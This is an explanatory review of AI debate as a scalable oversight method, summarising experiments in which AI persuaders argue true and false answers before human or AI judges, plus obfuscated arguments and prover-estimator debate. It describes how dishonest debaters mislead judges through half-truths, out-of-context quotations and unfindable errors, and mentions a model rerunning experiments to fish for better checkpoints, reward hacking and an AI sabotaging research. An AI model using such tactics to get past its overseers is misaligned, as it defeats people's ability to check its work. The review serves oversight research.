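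An AI persuader would find a false theorem much harder to defend if the judge insisted on a Lean proof than if the judge accepted an ordinary argument. If the kernel and the translation into Lean are both sound, even a highly skilled model can't produce a proof of a false statement. A model that went along with a competition problem that had been altered to make it false would have to fail, admit the problem was false or prove something else. This advantage for the truth doesn't depend on how well the judge can follow the proof.

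Most empirical sciences have nothing comparable. A computer can check the arithmetic in a drug trial, but not whether the patients took the pills or whether the researchers ran three other trials that failed. Repeating the work is the nearest equivalent, and in Epoch's experiment that would cost thousands of dollars in computing for each method. Owen and Bye could more cheaply read the models' transcripts, where Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone with only the finished write-up would have had little reason to suspect the reruns.

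## Does a second AI arguing the other side expose the falsehood?

Each side in a debate has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out. Experiments since 2022 suggest that debate helps a judge most when the opponent can show them a fact they are missing. The benefit is smaller, and sometimes disappears, when the judge already has all the information and the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

### Stories the judge cannot read

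Many debate experiments ask judges questions about science fiction stories several thousand words long. Each question has a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Judges almost never know the stories beforehand, so any improvement in their accuracy has to come from what the persuaders tell them.

The first attempts to help people judge answers by showing them both sides failed. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for each answer in up to 500 characters and to pick out short extracts in support. Judges, who had 90 seconds to look at the story, did better with the extracts than without them, but adding the arguments didn't help. The researchers suspected that the two sides needed to answer each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension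 Questions* (2022) they added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with just the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read both rounds of arguments, a difference that could be chance.

In both experiments the judges could search the story, so the arguments may have had little to add. Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their persuaders, many of them university debaters, could show the judge short passages that the software marked as genuine. In 91% of debates the judges started nearly undecided, giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance. They were right in the end in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although a typical debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

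Debate lost its advantage over a single persuader when GPT-4 replaced the human persuaders, probably because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for false answers. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right answer. When humans argued alone for the wrong answer, judges chose the right one 60% of the time, so an opponent had more to expose.

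Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a stronger AI persuader. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one it expected to be most convincing. These are the shares of questions that judges got right in the two experiments:

| Experiment | Persuaders | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
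| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

As Khan and colleagues made the persuaders more convincing, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In debates, the extra skill helped the side defending the truth more. The debate result is encouraging for oversight because training tends to make models more persuasive.

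Part of debate's benefit comes from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate against copies of themselves. An AI judge got 82.5% of the easier questions right after a debate and 73.5% after reading a single consultant arguing for one answer. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7% and 56.7%. When the judge instead read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, it got 82.2% of the easier questions and 62.0% of the harder ones right. Hearing the other side therefore accounts for nearly all of debate's nine-point advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones.

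### Why the quotations have to be genuine

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story's words exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. When the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because the persuader with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations, so the persuaders' arguments, on balance, helped the false side.

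Without verified quotations, a persuader could invent a different plot in which the wrong answer is correct. If one side says that the captain dies and the other says that she escapes, a judge who can't see the book has little evidence for choosing between them. A verified quotation describing her funeral would settle the question. Khan and colleagues expect that useful forms of debate in other subjects will need something similar, such as trusted data in science.

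A persuader can still mislead with genuine quotations by taking them out of context. The opponent then has to find the passage that changes their meaning, and often doesn't. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. In consultancy, where there is no opponent to supply it, 52% of the mistakes involved judges who never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges therefore need an opponent to expose half-truths, because checking quotations mainly protects against invented facts.

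A falsehood that fits the judge's intuition may be harder to expose. Among the cases the judge got wrong, the dishonest persuader had played on a false intuition in 29% of debates and 24% of consultancies. Those were only about seven of the 154 debates and six of the 96 consultancies, too few to show whether an opponent helps.

These results also apply mainly to plausible falsehoods. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer to each question, partly because their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If the wrong answers had been as hard to defend as the half-full jar on day 5, judges would probably have been more accurate in both debate and consultancy.

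### Mathematics, code and logic

A quotation can settle what happens in a story, but it can't show whether a calculation is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared nine sets of questions, using AI models as persuaders and judges. In three sets, only the persuaders could see a relevant text. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the persuaders saw.

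Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with a judge answering alone, it clearly helped only when the text was hidden from the judge, and it helped slightly or not at all on the other questions. Even on the hidden-text questions, judges did better reading the text themselves than watching a debate about it.

One of the sets was TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. The main results combine it with mathematics and logic, so they don't show whether an opponent exposes a misconception more easily than a technical falsehood.

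The researchers suggest that AI judges may also have too little training in judging debates, since developers train models mainly to answer questions, not to judge arguments between two other models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines in more detail when an opponent helps with technical questions. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Unlike in most debate experiments, neither side had to defend something it thought was false.

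The researchers tried five pairs of models. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected right ones about as often as before.

The successful pairs differed from the rest in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge only has to work through that case, which makes the check much shorter. But a judge can also rely on the critic instead of checking. One of the unsuccessful judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, but in only 31%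 of its correct verdicts after a debate. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Nearly all of the critic's effect came from its opening statement. In the successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals changed no more than 6% of verdicts, so an opponent who can point to the flaw apparently needs to do so only once.

### Claims people already have opinions about

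Judges may have strong opinions about vaccines or masks, whereas they have no reason to care how an obscure story ends. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones.

 

The judges assessed 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones (true). GPT-4o argued one or both sides and could cite sources. This is how often judges were right before and after:

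| Judges' general views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The two groups began with similar accuracy, so the claims tested detailed knowledge more than which side people were on. Debate did better than consultancy overall, though its lead among sceptics could be due to chance.

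Among mainstream judges, the second AI helped mostly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. The published figures imply that judges went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both methods. But they went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates.

Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges initially held with low confidence, but 33% of those they held with at least 70% confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident mistakes, although the difference from debate could be due to chance. An opponent may therefore do more to keep a judge from accepting a new falsehood than to correct one the judge already firmly believes.

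In the consultancies, a single persuader also did better when it argued for the truth. When the consultant disagreed with the judge, it won 75% of the time if it was right and 51% if it was wrong, so about half the judges who started with the right answer still gave it up.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI judges. AI judges given personas that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. It isn't clear why personas helped. The AI judges may have learned about COVID-19 research in training, so their scores don't show how well they would judge new claims. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

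### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and the imaging of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The experiments involved 507 people, and each participant in the main debate experiment judged one debate.

The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was measured among 92 people, of whom 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who heard a single consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

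The direction of these switches supports debate more strongly than the final scores do. The consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, and the nine-point gap at the end could be due to chance in groups of this size.

Debate also left many mistakes uncorrected. Before the debate, 45 of the 92 judges held a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after hearing the truth defended.

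Some of the falsehoods may have been unusually easy to refute. The persuader on the false side had to stay consistent with a false general claim. In a debate about American aviation policy, for example, the claim was that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the opponent could point to Concorde. A false claim about one detail of the policy would have left the opponent with less evidence to cite. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.

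Judges' confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, which used hidden stories. In one version of the Khan experiment, human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time. In the Carro study, which used a slightly different scale, judges who gave a confidence of 75 or more were right 74% of the time.

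Combining judges' answers may help. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers in threes, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve the results further.

The AI judges gave mixed results. These are their scores when the researchers did not tell them what to believe:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
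|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a very small model, are statistically clear. After the debates, Gemma scored slightly below random guessing. Most of the judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could correct few mistakes but could introduce many.

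The researchers also instructed AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that keeps to its assigned belief may be following instructions rather than failing to see the better argument.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold. That would explain why the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment gained so much more from debate, since those judges couldn't see the story.

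### When the persuader believes the falsehood

A second AI may have difficulty exposing an error that it also makes. If both persuaders are copies of one model, the copy assigned to the truth may have to defend an answer it would otherwise mark as wrong.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 on which every model gave a stable answer. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view, but GPT-5 rated their individual arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant.

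The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may lead to more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. Alternatively, the judge may have shared many of the persuaders' opinions. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. A judge like that would favour models defending a common opinion even if their arguments were worse. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model believes something false.

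*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* offers more direct evidence. In one version of the experiment, the persuader defended the answer it would have given anyway. Without an opponent, the judge was as easily convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge did slightly worse if the persuader was right but much better if it was wrong.

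In the main experiments, both persuaders were the same model, so when the first chose a wrong answer, its opponent argued for a correct answer that the same model had rejected. The judge still benefited. But some of those wrong answers were probably guesses, and a model may be worse at arguing against a wrong answer that it gives consistently.

Whether an opponent is worth adding also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose an opponent makes the judge 3 points less accurate when the model is right and 20 points more accurate when it is wrong. Overall accuracy then improves only if the model is wrong more than about 13% of the time. For training, an opponent might be worthwhile even below that rate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to reason badly, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

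A critic that is free to agree may endorse the falsehood. In the programming and logic experiments, critics that made mistakes usually endorsed a wrong solution rather than inventing a flaw in a right one. If the critic shares the first model's error, the judge hears two models agree on the wrong answer. Assigning the critic to disagree would avoid this, but the critic would then object to every correct solution too.

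The hardest case for debate would be a falsehood that both persuaders and the judge believe. The persuader defending the truth would have to argue well for a claim it thinks is false, to a judge who also thinks it is false. Current models reject most well-known myths, so they are more likely to share an error about a specialised subject than a popular misconception. None of these experiments isolated the case of a shared error.

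## Which false claims is debate most likely to miss?

A falsehood that everyone in the debate believes is only one of several kinds that an opponent may fail to expose. Irving and colleagues based the method on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can refute a false claim only under three conditions:

- It knows, or strongly suspects, that the claim is false.
- It can find the error.
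- It can show the error in a step that the judge assesses correctly.

If two AIs disagree about the solution to an equation, the judge can put each answer into the equation and see which one works. The judge has no such test for choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer to questions like these.

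The rules of a debate can also make a false claim harder to refute. Irving and colleagues had two AI debaters look at a handwritten digit and take turns revealing a total of six pixels to an AI judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the truthful debater won 88.9% of the time, even against the most effective of the nine possible lies. In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 4 was a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The truthful debater therefore couldn't show the best evidence against a 9, which is a blank space where its loop should close.

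### Where refutation breaks down

Nobody seems to have compared how well debate exposes different kinds of falsehood, so most of what follows is inferred from the three conditions.

With some unverifiable claims, the opponent doesn't know the truth either and has nothing to show the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, but a debate about a forecast can help the judge weigh the existing evidence. Often the best answer is that nobody knows, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says so. The debater would have to defend that answer against its opponent, since otherwise an AI could avoid every hard question by saying that nobody knows.

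An opponent who knows exactly what is wrong with a popular misconception may still lose the debate if the judge believes it. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may come to depend on something that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. For example, if the judge thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones even in a vacuum, a correct argument that relies on their falling at the same speed will look mistaken. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. This fits the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which debate corrected only a third of the mistakes judges were confident about.

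If both debaters believe the misconception, the judge hears from no one who knows it is false. Using a different model as the opponent might help. *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online discussion of the experiments on code and logic puzzles, includes the suggestion that a critic from the judge's model family may miss the same errors the judge does. The researchers planned to test critics from other families.

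Half-truths are difficult because the opponent may have to agree with every statement. To refute the seller who doesn't mention the crash, the opponent must know about the crash and be allowed to bring it up. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which the opponent had to challenge one statement, which didn't help when all the statements were true. They therefore also let debaters argue about which answer the statements support together.

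Ambiguous words caused similar trouble, because a debater could later claim to have meant whatever suited it best. Barnes and Christiano address this by saving a copy of the AI when it makes a statement and letting the opponent ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

Evidence can also mislead when it overlaps. Ten news articles about one drug trial are hardly better evidence than the trial itself, but they may look like ten independent pieces of evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate may fail on loosely defined tasks because it has no good way to combine overlapping evidence.

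A technical falsehood can be easy to expose even in a very long argument, if the opponent can find the error. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729, and the two argue about ever smaller steps until the judge has to check only a single inference. The opponent could also say which half of the argument contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. In a 300-step derivation with one wrong sign, nine rounds of halving would isolate the bad step, as long as the opponent knew which half was wrong each time.

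### Errors that nobody can find

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of non-expert judges.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check five. One check is enough if the opponent can name the bad step, but five steps chosen at random will include it only 5% of the time. A sound argument always passes five random checks and this flawed one passes 95% of the time, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. That should raise the judge's estimate of the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 51%.

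Random checks work much better when an argument would need many errors to reach a false conclusion. If 20 of the 100 steps were wrong, five checks would find at least one of them 68% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to check, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it.

The opponent could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. For example, computers can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding its factors. If a persuader divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, the opponent can be sure that this is false without knowing which range does. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem in practice, because the opponent could explain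 that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found false arguments in physics harder to tell from true ones.

One reason is that honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano present two honest physics arguments that have about 30 claims each, even with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement about any single claim was over whether it was about 100% or 96% likely. If 30 claims each had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be 29%. A judge would therefore need to estimate each claim's probability very precisely to reach the right verdict on the whole argument.

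An AI may not be able to avoid making a long argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument that is short for an AI to follow may become far too long when it is written out in steps that a person can judge. Human experts have a milder version of this problem. A chess grandmaster may see at once that a position is lost, but proving it to a beginner could require going through every possible reply.

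It isn't clear how often this would happen with AI debaters. The debaters in these experiments were people, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Michael and colleagues left it to future experiments on harder questions to show whether obfuscated arguments are an obstacle in practice.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. In outline, it works like this:

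1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points for having predicted the direction of the change and loses points for having got it wrong. The estimator's score is the reverse.
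5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement of a simple claim replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the estimator assigns a bridge a 50% chance of being safe. It then assigns a 90% chance to each of two independent subclaims, that the bridge can carry the traffic and that it can withstand the wind. If traffic and wind are the only dangers, the bridge has an 81% chance of being safe, so a prover that marked 50% as too low gains 31 points on average.

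Now take the argument with one wrong step in 100. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being the one. It thereby rejects the conclusion while rating every step as 99% likely. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it will gain one point 99 times out of 100 and lose 99 points the other time, for an average of zero. The prover can profit only by knowing something about the steps that the estimator doesn't. (A real debate would have to split the argument into a few pieces at a time, because each extra subclaim in a round multiplies the theoretical limit on the estimator's work by about eight.)

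Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average gains close to zero. An honest prover can be sure of winning, but only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fairly small.

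For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. If ten of the 40 have serious flaws, only 30 sound studies support the drug, which is not a majority. If those ten are equally likely to be any of the 40, each study has a 25% chance of being flawed and the claim is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 4. With a 1% doubt about each study, the doubt about the claim is at most 4%. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can mean a 100% doubt about the conclusion.

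The method therefore rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish a sound but unstable argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since an unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest prover win. Rejecting correct arguments could still make the method much less useful in subjects that depend on long chains of reasoning. Many mathematical proofs depend on such chains, although a computer can check a proof if someone writes it formally.

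An earlier version of the theory's main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers found and fixed the error before joining as authors. Practical tests have barely begun. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their test as the first complete one, using language models trained on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report problems with the incentives, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

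### When judges make predictable mistakes

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a person's judgement, so it doesn't solve the problem of judges who hold misconceptions. Random mistakes do less harm in training than consistent ones. If a judge picks the wrong side in a random 10% of debates, honest answers still win 90% of the time. But if the judge is always wrong about one subject, the AI learns to give false answers about it.

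Asking more people helps with random errors, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) notes, but it can make shared errors worse. If three judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 78% of the time. If a common misconception cuts each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 35% of the time.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is an imaginary AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by producing false results. The company trains the AI through debate and continues the training while the AI is in use. This training can make the AI honest only if people's judgements don't contain too much systematic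 error. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't know how much error would be too much.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges on subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, but acknowledge that the results may not apply elsewhere. In other subjects, researchers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Debaters could also be allowed to block claims that people tend to get wrong. The sketch covers only questions about AI research and leaves out value judgements, partly because Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less biased on such technical matters. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, also warns that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

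Debate may miss half-truths too. In the sketch, another version of the AI checks each finished research paper by debating questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, so a paper made up of true but misleading statements might pass. An AI might also define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each looks right on its own but the conclusion doesn't follow. Questioning saved copies would help, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument as a whole is "not strong with current techniques".

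### How much weaker can the judge be?

Irving and colleagues assume that the two debaters are about equally capable, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. Using two copies of the same model avoids this problem. But the judge is weaker than the debaters by design.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer. Elo ratings, used here to measure models' general ability, come from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in 11. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other tests, such as spotting malicious code.

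A judge who guesses will be right half the time in debate, so the 51.7% suggests that a debate would be of almost no use to a judge with that score. Scores on the other tests are far lower, but guessing almost never works in those.

More encouragingly, Engels and colleagues found that judges improved as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. They expected the second finding because the debaters work against each other. The main result comes from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where better judges may simply have known more of the answers. The pattern was similar for questions about stories and logic, but judges hardly improved on a set of yes-or-no questions. Each set had only 20 questions and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the experiment can't show which kinds of false claims get past a judge.

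### Remedies

Each remedy helps with some falsehoods and does little about others:

| Weakness | Possible remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't see the facts | Verified quotations and other trusted sources | Worked in debates about stories |
| A long proof contains an error | Formal checking by computer | Works in mathematics, but most other subjects have nothing similar |
| Nobody can find the error | Prover-estimator debate | A mathematical proof, with problems in an early experiment |
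| True statements mislead | Let the opponent challenge the overall conclusion and question earlier statements | Barnes and Christiano developed these rules in small trials with people |
| The judge believes the falsehood | Select or train judges, or block claims that people tend to get wrong | Mostly proposals |
| Both debaters believe the falsehood | Use different models, or feedback from outside the debate | Mostly proposals |
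| Nobody can know the answer | Let debaters and judges say so | Rarely tested, because most experiments make the judge pick an answer |

Barnes and Christiano tried selecting judges after finding that workers recruited online often judged badly, apparently because some were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and, to keep out physics experts, got at least one easy physics question wrong. They don't report how much this improved the verdicts. Irving and colleagues suggest that instructions may also help, since people can score higher on science tests when the wording directs them to what is known rather than what they believe.

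More rounds of argument may protect a judge when an AI is learning to please it. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) had models produce several answers to coding, logic and mathematics problems and kept the ones that a weaker judge liked best. This sometimes favoured answers that suited the judge's weaknesses, and longer debates reduced the problem. Extra rounds had made almost no difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but that study did not select answers for their appeal to the judge.

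If the debaters and the judge all believe the same falsehood, the correction has to come from outside the debate. Someone can run the code, repeat the experiment, ask a specialist or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. This kind of feedback made people warier of a misleading AI in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it may be slow or expensive. Kenton and colleagues could detect reward hacking in the model they trained without an opponent because they knew the right answers to their mathematics problems. Without those answers, the judge's rising approval would have looked like a success.
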